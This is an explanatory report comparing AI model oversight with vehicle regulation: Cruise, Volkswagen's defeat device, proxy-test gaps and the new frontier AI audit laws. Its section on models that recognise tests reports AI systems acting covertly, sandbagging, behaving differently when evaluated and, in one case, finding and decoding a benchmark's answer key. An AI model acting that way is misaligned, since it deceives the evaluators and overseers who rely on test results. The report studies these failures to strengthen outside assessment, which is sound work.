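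The DMV says it saw only the part of the video up to the first stop and learned about the dragging from another government agency. Cruise maintained that it had shown the DMV everything. The DMV received its own copy on 13 October. California's Public Utilities Commission, which regulates taxis, got the full video on 19 October, after a Cruise employee described the crash by phone without mentioning the dragging.

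The penalties came from four authorities over about a year:

- The DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars on 24 October 2023. It said the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information.
- The Public Utilities Commission imposed a penalty of $112,500 in June 2024.
- NHTSA imposed a $1.5 million penalty in September 2024 and required Cruise to report more about its operations for at least two years.
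- In November 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation. It paid a $500,000 criminal fine under an agreement that postponed prosecution.

The fines came to about $2.1 million, which was small compared with the more than $10 billion that GM had spent on Cruise. Losing the permits did Cruise far more harm. It stopped driverless operations across the country and recalled 950 cars to update their software. Its chief executive resigned, and the company dismissed nine other executives and cut about a quarter of its staff. GM stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

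Cruise had hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate. Much of what the public knows about those meetings comes from the firm's report, published in January 2024. The firm blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators, but found no evidence that employees had intended to mislead them. That finding is hard to reconcile with the later admission to prosecutors. The firm, which Cruise was paying, gave a detailed and damaging account of events but was more generous about the company's motives.

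A pre-launch test with a dummy under the car might have prevented the dragging, but it couldn't have prevented Cruise's misleading reports. Those came to light because the crash happened on a public street, several agencies had a reason to ask about it, and at least two of them compared their information. Cruise also faced legal consequences for what it omitted from a required report, whereas an omission from a voluntary safety report might only have reduced trust in the company.

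### A safety case for an AI model

An AI developer's risk report already has much in common with a safety case. Larch's developer might argue that the risk of the model helping someone start an epidemic is low because the model refuses dangerous requests, attackers can't easily get round the refusals, and the company would notice and block anyone who tried. The 97% refusal rate is evidence for the first claim but provides little support for the other two. An assessor could ask for the missing evidence, as a vehicle authority could with the robotaxi.

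A management audit also transfers fairly well. An auditor could pick one worrying result from Larch's tests and trace who saw it, what they decided and whether the published card mentions it. The auditor would need to choose the result from the original records, because the staff who prepared the file would probably choose one they had handled well.

The comparison is weaker on the standard for safety. The robotaxi has to match a careful human driver on certain streets in certain weather. No comparable benchmark exists for Larch, which will answer questions on almost any subject from anyone with an account. Some of Larch's users will also look for its weaknesses, whereas few pedestrians try to cause a collision.

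Crash statistics let outsiders check a vehicle safety case against what happens on the road. In a 2025 paper, Kusano and colleagues, researchers at the robotaxi company Waymo, compared 56.7 million driverless miles with estimates for human drivers in the same cities and reported 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. Waymo supplied the mileage, but police, hospitals and insurers also keep records of crashes. If Larch helped someone make a virus, the police might never discover which model had been involved, and no regulator could responsibly wait for enough epidemics to calculate a rate. A developer could instead report warning signs, such as successful attempts to get round the model's refusals, though a low count might only mean that the developer had looked less carefully.

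Recall would be technically easier for an AI model than for a car if the model runs on the developer's own computers, since the developer could switch it off in minutes. But if users can download the model, nobody can retrieve all the copies. The EU's AI Act lets the Commission order companies to withdraw or recall general-purpose models, but no US agency has a power over AI equivalent to NHTSA's power to recall cars.

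A regulator also has to know which product it is dealing with. Cars, like AI models, now receive software updates, and separate UN rules require manufacturers to control those updates and check whether they affect an approval. AI models have no equivalent approval to show customers when a model sold under the same name has become a different product. A public register of versions, with a rule on which changes require new tests, would help.

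NHTSA buys cars from dealers to test them. The same approach would be only partly useful for AI, because a regulator with an ordinary account could test only the public version of Larch. It would need a legal right to test any version that engineers use inside the company.

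## Proxy tests and how they fail

A proxy test, such as running a car on laboratory rollers or putting questions to the public version of Larch, is a good guide to the real quantity only if three conditions hold:

- The measure tracks the real quantity, so that a better test result means a better result in practice.
- The tested item matches the one in use.
- The item does not behave differently under test.

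Cars have failed on all three, and researchers have measured enough of them on real roads to know how large the errors were.

### Fuel consumption on rollers and on the road

Before a car can get type approval in Europe, technicians run it on rollers through a fixed pattern of speeds and record the fuel it burns and the carbon dioxide (CO₂) it emits. The result appears in the car's official documents, affects its tax in many countries and counts towards the manufacturer's legal emissions target. Researchers compare it with consumption on the road:

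gap = (road − test) ÷ test

The European Commission's *Commission report under Article 12(3) of Regulation (EU) 2019/631* (2024) gives averages for cars first registered in 2021. Petrol cars used 7.89 litres per 100 km on the road, 23.7% more than the 6.38 litres measured in the official test. Someone who drove 15,000 km a year would buy about 227 litres more than expected from the official figure. Diesel cars used 18.1% more fuel on the road than in the test.

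The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research non-profit, has tracked this gap for years. Its latest figures are from *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values* (Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff, 2026), except those for 2018, which are from an earlier ICCT analysis. The EU began replacing its old laboratory test in 2017, so the cars on sale in 2018 included some approved under the old test and some under the new one.

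| Cars first registered in | Laboratory test | Source of road data | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Old | German drivers' fuel logs | 4% |
| 2016 | Old | German drivers' fuel logs | 37% |
| 2018 | Old | German drivers' fuel logs | 33% |
| 2018 | New | German drivers' fuel logs | 8% |
| 2021 | New | Meters built into cars | 18% |
| 2023 | New | Meters built into cars | 19% |

The old test's gentle acceleration and limited fast driving can't by themselves explain why the gap grew ninefold, because the test had the same faults in 2001, when the gap was only 4%. Manufacturers had a strong incentive to lower the official figure, and they got better at doing so in ways that saved drivers little fuel.

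The new test clearly tracks road consumption better, but it is harder to tell whether the gap has started growing again. The rise from 18% to 19% is small, and weighting the 2023 sample to match all new cars changes that year's figure by about three percentage points. The gap in drivers' logs also rose, but it was only 11–12% in the same years, perhaps because the logs mostly leave out company cars. In an earlier analysis of such logs, the ICCT (2024) estimated a gap of 14.1% for 2022.

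A gap matters most when people use the proxy to judge progress. Between 2018 and 2023, the average official emissions of new cars, excluding those with no exhaust emissions, fell by 16%, but Díaz and colleagues estimate that their emissions on the road fell by 1%.

Plug-in hybrids have much larger gaps. These cars can run on a battery or on fuel, so the official calculation has to assume how much of the distance people will drive on electricity. Suppose a car burns 7 litres per 100 km on petrol and none on its battery. If the calculation assumes 80% electric driving, the official figure is 1.4 litres. If owners rarely plug in and drive only 30% of the distance on electricity, they use 4.9 litres, a gap of 250%. The actual average gap was 265% for cars registered in 2021 and 401% for those registered in 2023, so the 2023 cars emitted about five times the official amount. The error comes mostly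 from the assumption about drivers, and the measurements on the rollers may be accurate. The EU is now revising that assumption in two steps, in 2025 and 2027.

### When the test car differs from the one on sale

A car on rollers meets no wind or hills, so engineers first let it coast on a track and time how quickly it slows. They then set the rollers to resist the wheels by the same amount. If the coasting results are too favourable, the laboratory in effect tests a car with less drag than the one customers buy.

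This happened with Hyundai and Kia cars in the United States. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) checked some models after drivers complained about fuel use and found more resistance than the companies had reported. In 2012 the companies lowered the official fuel economy of many models, mostly by one or two miles per gallon. According to the government, the companies had picked favourable coasting results instead of averaging all of them. In 2014 they paid a $100 million penalty in a settlement that covered about 1.2 million vehicles.

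### Volkswagen's diesels

By 2012 researchers had found that diesel cars in Europe emitted more nitrogen oxides (NOx, gases that aggravate asthma) on the road than in the laboratory. The ICCT wanted to show European legislators that cleaner diesels were feasible, so it looked for good examples in the United States, where the limits were stricter. Thiruvengadam (2019), one of the West Virginia University engineers who did the testing, gives this as the purpose of the study, which was not intended to catch cheating.

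In 2013, Thompson, Carder and colleagues fitted three diesel cars with portable exhaust analysers and drove them on motorways, in cities and up and down hills in California. Their 2014 report, *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, does not name the cars, but Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests* identifies them as a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW. The team also had the two Volkswagens tested on rollers at the state's laboratory. The American limit was about 0.04 grams of NOx per kilometre.

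| Car | NOx on rollers, official test | NOx on the road, compared with the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Jetta | 0.022 g/km, within the limit | 15 to 35 times the limit |
| Passat | 0.016 g/km, within the limit | 5 to 20 times the limit |
| BMW | Not tested on rollers | At or below the limit, but about 10 times the limit in the hills |

These figures did not prove that Volkswagen had cheated. In WVU Today's *WVU emissions researchers help address automotive industry and regulatory challenges* (2017), Carder said that emissions three or four times higher on the road than in the laboratory would not surprise him. The BMW did badly in the hills, and the Passat met the limit on parts of a long trip to Washington State, while cruising at a steady speed on flat road. The engineers also warned that three cars were too few to support general conclusions. But the two Volkswagens had passed in the laboratory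 and then exceeded the limit by a wide margin in ordinary driving, and that difference needed an explanation.

The ICCT took the results to the EPA and the California Air Resources Board. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled cars in December 2014 to update their software. California's engineers tested the updated cars and found they still emitted far too much. The regulators then made clear that they would not approve Volkswagen's 2016 diesels without an adequate explanation, and on 3 September 2015 the company admitted that it had installed a "defeat device".

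The device was software that detected an official test from clues such as the position of the steering wheel, which hardly moves when a car is on rollers. It ran the full emissions controls only during the test. In normal driving the cars emitted up to 40 times the limit, according to the California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*. EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* says about 590,000 cars in the United States had such software, including larger models that regulators identified later. In 2017 Volkswagen pleaded guilty to three crimes, including obstruction of justice for destroying documents, and agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty.

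The EPA had already been checking cars after sale. It reviewed manufacturers' tests of used cars and tested a few dozen vehicles a year itself, but neither programme revealed the problem because both relied on standard laboratory tests, which the software could recognise. Testing ten times as many cars in the same way would probably not have revealed it either.

### Tests that are harder to recognise

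American regulators made their tests less predictable. In September 2015 the EPA announced that it would add screening for defeat devices, and California told all manufacturers to expect extra tests. That November, the California Air Resources Board (2015) told Volkswagen that it had since tried its new methods on the company's larger diesels. The EPA issued a second notice of violation the same day, and within three weeks Volkswagen officials said that all its American 3.0-litre diesels since 2009 contained a defeat device.

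The EU began testing emissions on public roads in 2017, with analysers like those the West Virginia team had used. Regulators had been working on road tests before the scandal, and the ICCT (2014) had gathered measurements from 15 diesel cars over 97 trips. Traffic and weather vary, so it is harder for a car's software to detect the test, and software that cut emissions controls on ordinary roads would show up in the results. The variation also makes the measurements less exact, and at first the EU allowed cars to emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit on the road.

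A later ICCT report shows why Europe needed these tests. The ICCT reviewed measurements of diesel cars built before the road tests began and classed 77% to 100% of results as "suspicious", depending on the dataset. It set the threshold for "suspicious" itself and inferred from exhaust emissions that a defeat device was likely present, so this is weaker evidence than Volkswagen's admission.

The EU now has a better way to measure fuel use than a proxy test. Since 2021, new cars have had to carry a meter that records all the fuel they use and the distance they travel. Because the meter is always running, a manufacturer can't improve the result by making a car use less fuel only during a test. But the manufacturers build the meters and have so far collected the published data. The first dataset, after the Commission had removed unusable records, covered 7.2% of the cars registered that year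 and came largely from a few companies. The meters also don't record NOx, so they wouldn't have detected Volkswagen's emissions cheating.

EU law also requires manufacturers to provide the technical data that recognised third parties need to test cars independently. To be recognised, a third party must have a legitimate interest in public safety or the environment and access to suitable test facilities. The West Virginia team had no such status, and its study happened because a charity-funded organisation paid for it.

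### Crash-test stars

Many car buyers rely on a proxy when they compare safety ratings. Euro NCAP is an organisation whose members include governments, motoring clubs and insurers. It crashes new cars in laboratories, tests features such as automatic braking, and awards up to five stars, but it cannot keep a car off the market.

Euro NCAP's star ratings are among the few proxies with evidence linking them to real outcomes. *Comparison between Euro NCAP test results and real-world crash data* (Kullgren, Lie and Tingvall, 2010) used Swedish records of collisions between cars. People in five-star cars had a 23% lower risk of serious or fatal injury than people in two-star cars. Their risk of death alone was 68% lower, though that estimate has a wide margin of error because deaths were rare.

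Even so, buyers can misread the stars. The frontal crash results are comparable only between cars of similar weight, so a light five-star car may protect its driver less well in a collision than a heavy four-star one. The requirements also get stricter over time, which is why the Fiat Punto earned five stars in 2005 and none in 2017, although it was much the same car.

American crash tests show how narrowly a manufacturer can meet a requirement. In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety began crashing cars into a barrier at the front corner on the driver's side, and manufacturers strengthened their designs. In 2016 the institute ran the same test on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs, all of which it had rated "good" on the driver's side. Only one did well enough for the same rating. The earlier results were accurate, but they were much less useful for judging how well the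 cars protected passengers than how well they protected drivers.

### Accounts that imitate users

To study what a platform recommends, researchers create accounts, have software watch or click in a set pattern, and record what appears. This doesn't require access to internal data, although platforms' rules often forbid such accounts.

In 2021 the Wall Street Journal ran more than 100 automated accounts on TikTok and programmed one of them to linger on sad videos. After about 36 minutes, 93% of the videos on that account's feed were about sadness or depression. TikTok objected that real people have varied interests. The objection has some force, because the experiment shows what TikTok would recommend to someone who watched only in that way, but not how many people do.

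In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024) gave automated accounts the viewing histories of real users. Some accounts kept copying what the person watched next, while others switched to following YouTube's recommendations. The accounts that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos on average. Simple test accounts would not have revealed this difference, because they provide no human choices to compare with the algorithm's.

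A platform may also recognise a test account. From about 2014 Uber used a program called Greyball in cities where officials were trying to catch its drivers working illegally. According to the New York Times, which revealed the program in 2017, Uber looked for signs that a user was an official, such as a credit card linked to a police credit union. It then showed suspected officials a version of the app with imaginary cars, and any real driver who accepted their ride would cancel. An inspector relying on the app could have concluded that Uber had hardly any drivers nearby.

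### The public model as a stand-in

An outsider who tests the public Larch to check its developer's 97% figure needs all three conditions to hold. The first two are in doubt because the original requests are secret and the public model may be a different version. Larch may also respond differently if it detects that it is being tested.

In April 2025, Meta released one version of Llama 4 Maverick but advertised the ranking of another. The advertised version had placed second on LMArena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. It was an experimental version that Meta had tuned for conversation. When LMArena added the version people could download, that version ranked 32nd. Meta had described the ranked version as experimental, but LMArena said the company should have made the difference clearer.

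The website could correct its ranking within days because Meta had released a model that anyone could test. If a developer ran its virus tests on one version of Larch and sold another, outsiders would not be able to compare the two.

### Errors in the benchmark itself

Outsiders often compare models using a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 programming problems from real software projects. A model receives the code and a description of a fault, writes a repair, and is scored on whether the repair passes the benchmark's automatic tests. OpenAI helped create this version in 2024 by having programmers remove bad problems.

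In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit that found many more. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, the company examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had flawed tests that rejected correct repairs. For example, a test might require a function to have a particular name that the description never mentioned.

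OpenAI chose problems that models failed, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. Still, at least 82 of the 500 problems, or 16%, were faulty. A programmer who fixed every bug correctly but could not guess the hidden requirements might score no more than 84%.

The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. A model that has memorized the published fix can pass even an unfair test. Faulty tests lowered scores and leaked answers raised them, and nobody could tell from a final score how large either effect was. OpenAI competes on this benchmark and had an interest in how people interpreted the results, but its criticism also applied to its own models.

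The same problems could affect a test about viruses. If the answer key wrongly marked a useful answer as useless, the model would look safer than it was. Outsiders can check a public benchmark for such errors, but with a private one they depend on the developer to look for them and report what it finds.

### Models that recognise a test

A language model can detect that it is being tested even if no one programmed it to. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, gave models 1,000 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. Given one transcript of each kind, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the test transcript as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time. Guessing would score 50%, and the human comparison group scored 92%.

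A model can recognise a test without behaving differently in it. Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), from Apollo Research (which tests models for deception) and OpenAI, looked for a causal link between the two in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They put models in situations that encouraged covert acts, such as hiding information from the user or deliberately doing badly on a test, then trained the models to reason about rules against such acts. After the training, OpenAI's o3 acted covertly in 0.4% of cases, down from 13%.

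The trained models also wrote more often in their reasoning that they might be in a test. When the researchers altered that reasoning, the models acted covertly less often if it identified the situation as a test and more often if it did not. Some of the fall from 13% to 0.4% may therefore have come from models recognising the test instead of becoming more honest, though the researchers could not determine how much. The scenarios were also artificial and designed to provoke bad behaviour, so neither figure estimates how often o3 deceives ordinary users.

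By 2026, models' ability to recognise tests was limiting what outside testers could conclude. Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that an early version tested by Apollo Research said so often that it was being evaluated that Apollo decided not to give a formal assessment. Apollo did not think it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. Apollo deserves credit for not reporting the model's good behaviour as a pass.

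The following month Anthropic described a case in which a model scored higher on a test of ability because it recognised the test. BrowseComp is a benchmark of questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. On two of its 1,266 questions, Opus 4.6 searched for a long time without success, suspected that the question came from a benchmark, worked out which one, and found and decoded the answer key. The two questions barely changed the total score, but an examiner who saw only the answers would have credited the model with finding the facts.

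The comparison with Volkswagen is only partly useful, because engineers wrote the car's software to cheat and investigators could eventually find the instructions. A model may behave better in tests without anyone intending it, and there may be no line of code to find. Models also write down only some of their reasoning, so a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Anthropic has tried to get round this by suppressing signals inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 that seemed to represent being tested, which an outsider with an ordinary account can't do. The model then misbehaved somewhat more often.

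The remedies for cars have rough equivalents in AI testing. Testers can make their scenarios more realistic, much as regulators moved emissions tests onto the road. OpenAI has also had a new model respond to real ChatGPT conversations before release. A developer could go further and monitor what Larch does for actual customers, as fuel meters do for cars. Outsiders can write realistic scenarios, but they don't have the customers' conversations, and developers have a good privacy reason not to share them freely.

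### What an outsider's result can refute

Suppose the system card claims that Larch cannot give useful help with making a virus more contagious. If an outsider obtains one such answer from the public version, and virologists confirm that it would help, the claim is false, at least for that version. The outsider did not need a perfect proxy, because the dangerous answer is itself what people were worried about. Similarly, measuring a Jetta's emissions at 35 times the limit on a Californian road showed what the car emitted there, regardless of its results on laboratory rollers.

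Finding nothing is much weaker evidence. Suppose the outsider sends 300 dangerous requests and Larch gives no useful help. If Larch helps with a proportion p of such requests, the chance of seeing no help in 300 independent attempts is (1 − p)^300, which is still 5% when p is about 1%. So the result is compatible with roughly 100 dangerous answers per 10,000 requests. Sending more requests would lower that number, but only for requests like the outsider's own, and a determined attacker might ask in ways the outsider never thought of. The lower number would also apply only to the version tested, and only if Larch had not recognised the test.

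In tests of ability, too, a success proves much more than a failure. If the public version of Larch breaks into a practice computer network, it has the ability to do so, but a failure may be due to a filter or the outsider's poor instructions.

An outsider would have the most trouble refuting the 97% figure. If Larch refused only 85% of the outsider's requests, the developer could reply that those requests were different or that the model had changed, and either might be true. To settle the question, the outsider would need the original requests and the original version of the model, which means access inside the company. The 85% would still be a good reason for a regulator to demand an explanation. The West Virginia results led to a confession because two regulators could refuse to approve the next year's cars until Volkswagen explained the results.

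## Laws that require outside assessment of frontier developers

American AI companies don't need a regulator's approval to release a model, so no US agency could put pressure on Larch's developer by withholding approval, as regulators did with Volkswagen. Lawmakers have begun to create other means of outside assessment. Illinois has passed the first state law that requires large frontier developers to undergo a yearly audit, and the EU can now evaluate models itself.

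| Rule | Developers covered | What an outsider examines, and when | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Those with revenue above $500 million | Nothing, unless the developer chooses to involve someone | No audit to enforce |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Those with revenue above $500 million | Compliance with the law's rules on safety frameworks and disclosure, every year from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
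| EU Code of Practice | Companies that signed it and have a model with "systemic risk" | The model, as part of the developer's risk assessment | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking the AI Act |
| EU AI Act | Companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU | The model, whenever the Commission decides to evaluate it | The same |
| FRONTIER Act (a bill in Congress) | Those above set levels of revenue and AI spending | Compliance every year and, at the largest companies, adequacy every six months | $1 million a day for breaking the audit and disclosure rules |
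| White House accord | The six companies that signed it | Safety | None |

### Disclosure without an audit in California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which legislators amended in 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Under both laws, a large frontier developer must publish a safety framework that describes how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the safeguards against them. When it releases a model, it must also report the extent to which outside evaluators were involved.

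A developer can comply by reporting that nobody outside the company tested the model. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) confirms that neither state requires an independent audit. California's later laws on AI auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405, did not add that requirement. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required yearly audits, but Governor Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

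Even so, a developer that falsely claims to have used outside evaluators could now face a penalty, and readers can compare what companies report. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American think tank AEI, defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

Some accounts give New York different thresholds. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) mentions harm to 100 people and computing costs of $100 million, figures that match the RAISE Act before its amendment. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine describes the current definition of catastrophic risk as virtually identical to California's.

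### Who audits whom in Illinois

The Illinois Senate passed SB 315 by 52 votes to 5 in May 2026, and the House passed it by 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July and complained that Congress and the president had been unwilling to pass something similar (WTTW News' *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026)).

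The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027, but developers don't have to publish a safety framework or hire an auditor until 1 January 2028. A company that becomes a large frontier developer after that date has 90 days to hire an auditor. The act requires developers to "annually retain" an auditor but sets no deadline for the auditor to finish, so the first reports might not appear until 2029.

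The auditor checks compliance with Section 10 of the act, under which a large developer must:

- publish a framework on ten topics, including its thresholds for dangerous capabilities and the risks from using models inside the company, and comply with it;
- publish a report with each new or substantially modified model that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results;
- send the state a summary of its assessments of internal use, normally every three months;
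- avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about its compliance with the framework.

Under the act's text, an auditor need not examine whether a developer reports serious incidents within 72 hours or protects whistleblowers, because those duties are in sections the audit requirement doesn't cover. Levi and colleagues and the law firm Cooley describe the audit more broadly, as covering all of the developer's obligations under the act.

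A developer can use a system card as the report that must accompany a model, so under the rule against misleading statements, the auditor would have to consider whether Larch's card misled anyone about catastrophic risk. If the developer had run the virus test five times and published only the best score, an auditor who found the other four could well object. But the act doesn't require the auditor to search for unreported runs or repeat any test. The developer also has a defence if its statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

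"Catastrophic risk" is a narrow term. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in one incident. In that incident, the model must give expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape its developer's or user's control. A card that exaggerated how well Larch protects children from self-harm would fall outside the definition.

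The developer chooses its auditor and doesn't need prior approval from a state agency or accreditation body. The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety, so an accounting firm could qualify by bringing in specialists.

The auditor and the developer must not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's pay must not depend on the result of the audit. The act doesn't define a financial interest. Shares would clearly count, but a large consulting contract might not. The act also doesn't require a waiting period after an auditor sells other services to the developer, or limit how many years the same firm can audit the developer. The EU has both rules for audits of online platforms. Generally accepted auditing standards, which the auditor must follow, may fill some of these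 gaps.

### Access and security limits

The developer must give the auditor all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything it published under the act. For Larch, that would include the full risk assessment behind the published summary. "Materials" should also cover test logs and committee minutes, but it less clearly covers interviews with engineers or a chance to use the model.

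To protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, national security or public safety, the developer may require the auditor to read documents on the developer's premises and may restrict taking notes, making copies, and keeping or removing documents. These limits make sense for a list of requests that successfully elicit help with a virus. But an auditor that couldn't take notes on 1,500 transcripts would struggle to show later how it reached its conclusion, and a second auditor would have little to review.

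The act does not expressly require these restrictions to be proportionate. A developer that made a proper audit impossible would presumably have failed to get the required audit, but the Attorney General might have to prove that in court.

### The report and who receives it

The auditor's signed report must contain:

- a description of whether the developer has "substantially complied" with Section 10;
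- any material deviations, the reasons for them and recommended improvements;
- a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls, including whether it has given senior staff responsibility for them and the power to act;
- the names of the people who worked on the audit, any conflicts of interest they have and the auditor's procedures for managing conflicts;
- the audit's methods and the nature of the information the auditor reviewed.

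The act does not expressly require a list of what the auditor requested but did not receive. If the methods section doesn't mention test logs, for example, readers can't tell whether the developer refused to provide them or the auditor never asked for them.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy on its website. The developer makes the redactions itself and may remove whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe and justify what it removed as far as those concerns permit.

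Lawyers disagree about whether Illinois receives the full audit report or a redacted copy. Cooley says the developer must "provide the audit report" to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General, which sounds like the full report. Levi and colleagues say the state gets a redacted copy, and the enacted law supports them. It requires the developer to "transmit a copy of the redacted report", and if officials ask for access to the report, the developer may redact that version too.

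Another section of the act probably adds to the confusion by exempting "any unredacted version" in the state's possession from public records requests. The exemption would protect a full copy that officials obtained some other way, such as through a lawsuit, but it doesn't entitle them to one. Officials would therefore ordinarily rely on an auditor whose full findings they could not read. The developer must keep the unredacted report for as long as a frontier model is deployed, plus five years.

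The Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Violations include failing to have the audit, publish a required document or comply with the developer's own framework, and making a prohibited misleading statement. An unfavourable audit is not itself a violation, but it could lead the Attorney General to one, and Cooley warns developers that audit reports may become "roadmaps for regulators".

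$1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that the audit rule covers. Bad publicity or the loss of cautious customers would probably cost that company more. Injured people can't sue under the act, which also sets no penalty for an auditor who does poor work.

### What "substantially complied" means

The act does not define substantial compliance. Suppose the framework for Larch contains 40 commitments and the developer kept all but one, a review of how its own engineers were using the model. One auditor might conclude that the developer had substantially complied and list the missing review as a material deviation. Another might consider the review so important that missing it ruled out substantial compliance. Readers would learn more from the list of deviations than from the overall conclusion.

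A favourable conclusion would still be useful evidence that the developer had mostly kept its promises, including those about internal decisions that outsiders can't see.

Readers could learn very little from the conclusion about whether the promises were good enough. A framework must describe how the developer sets its danger thresholds and applies its safeguards, but the act sets no minimum for either. If Larch crossed a threshold, the developer could raise the threshold, publish the new framework with a justification within 30 days, and release the model in full compliance. An auditor might criticise the change but would not have to. A headline announcing that Larch had "passed its safety audit" would therefore be wrong, even if the auditor had done everything the law requires.

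### TechNet's objection

TechNet, the trade association that also opposed California's auditor registry, argued in committee that the Illinois bill would make private firms reach "highly subjective determinations" about AI safety without national standards, certifications or clear rules to guide them. Daniel Didech, the bill's House sponsor, replied that legislators had looked into whether anyone could do the work and had found a growing number of small specialist firms, as well as large international accounting firms, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*.

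Didech's reply shows that auditors exist, but TechNet was also asking what standard they would judge developers against. The act provides a better answer because the auditor mostly compares the developer's conduct with the developer's own framework and doesn't have to decide how much risk is acceptable.

The objection is stronger where a framework's promises are vague, or where an auditor must decide whether a deviation is material or a statement misleading. Financial auditors routinely make similar decisions, but they can draw on decades of professional guidance and court cases. Auditors of frontier developers will start with almost no guidance or precedent, and the act does not tell any agency to write guidance. The first few reports may therefore strongly influence what later auditors accept.

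### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose models most strictly when they have "systemic risk". It presumes that a model has such risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Developers must evaluate these models, but the Act does not expressly require them to use outside assessors.

That commitment comes from the Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, and signatories can use the Code to show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, while Meta refused.

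Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test a model for systemic risks in addition to their own tests. The evaluators need expertise in the risk concerned, experience of testing models and adequate information security, and they must agree to protect confidential information. The developer has to give them enough access, information and time. It can go without external evaluators in two situations:

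- The model is at least as safe, with regard to the risk in question, as one that has already been through the Code's risk assessment.
- The developer searched early for qualified evaluators, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and could not appoint any. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

External evaluators under the Code would test Larch itself, whereas an Illinois auditor could finish its work without querying the model. Evaluators could discover that Larch helps with viruses in ways its developer had missed, but they would be less likely to discover that managers had ignored a warning, because testing a model doesn't involve reading the managers' emails.

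The exception for developers that search for external evaluators and find none could become important, because a developer might offer terms that the few qualified organisations would not accept. The developer has to justify the absence of external evaluators to the Commission's AI Office, which can judge how thorough the search was.

### The Commission's own evaluations

The Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. The AI Office can evaluate a model when the developer's documents are not enough to establish whether it complies, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from the scientific panel of independent experts that advises the office.

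The Commission can carry out the evaluation itself or appoint experts, who must be independent of AI developers. It can request access to the model through an API or other technical means, including source code. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million, 200 times the largest penalty for a single violation in Illinois.

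Under this power the developer neither chooses nor hires the assessor, which removes the main weakness of the Illinois audit. But the Commission does not have to evaluate any particular model, so the power works more like NHTSA's spot checks on cars than like a yearly audit. How much it deters developers will depend on how often the Commission uses it and how many testers it can find.

### The White House accord

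The US federal government has so far relied on an accord that President Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. The accord includes having internal and external auditors assess safety. It is voluntary but leaves open the possibility of later regulation, according to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Trump has encouraged what he calls "self-policing".

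A signatory that never hired an external auditor would violate the accord but not the law. If it told customers it had, consumer protection authorities might treat the claim as deceptive. The accord could still help auditors gain experience before the Illinois requirement begins, if the companies let them do serious work.

### The FRONTIER Act

Congress is considering a binding alternative. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) in the House on 23 July 2026. It developed from their earlier draft, the Great American AI Act. As introduced, the bill would require two kinds of assessment.

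| | Compliance audit | Adequacy assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered, by their figures for the past three years | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development |
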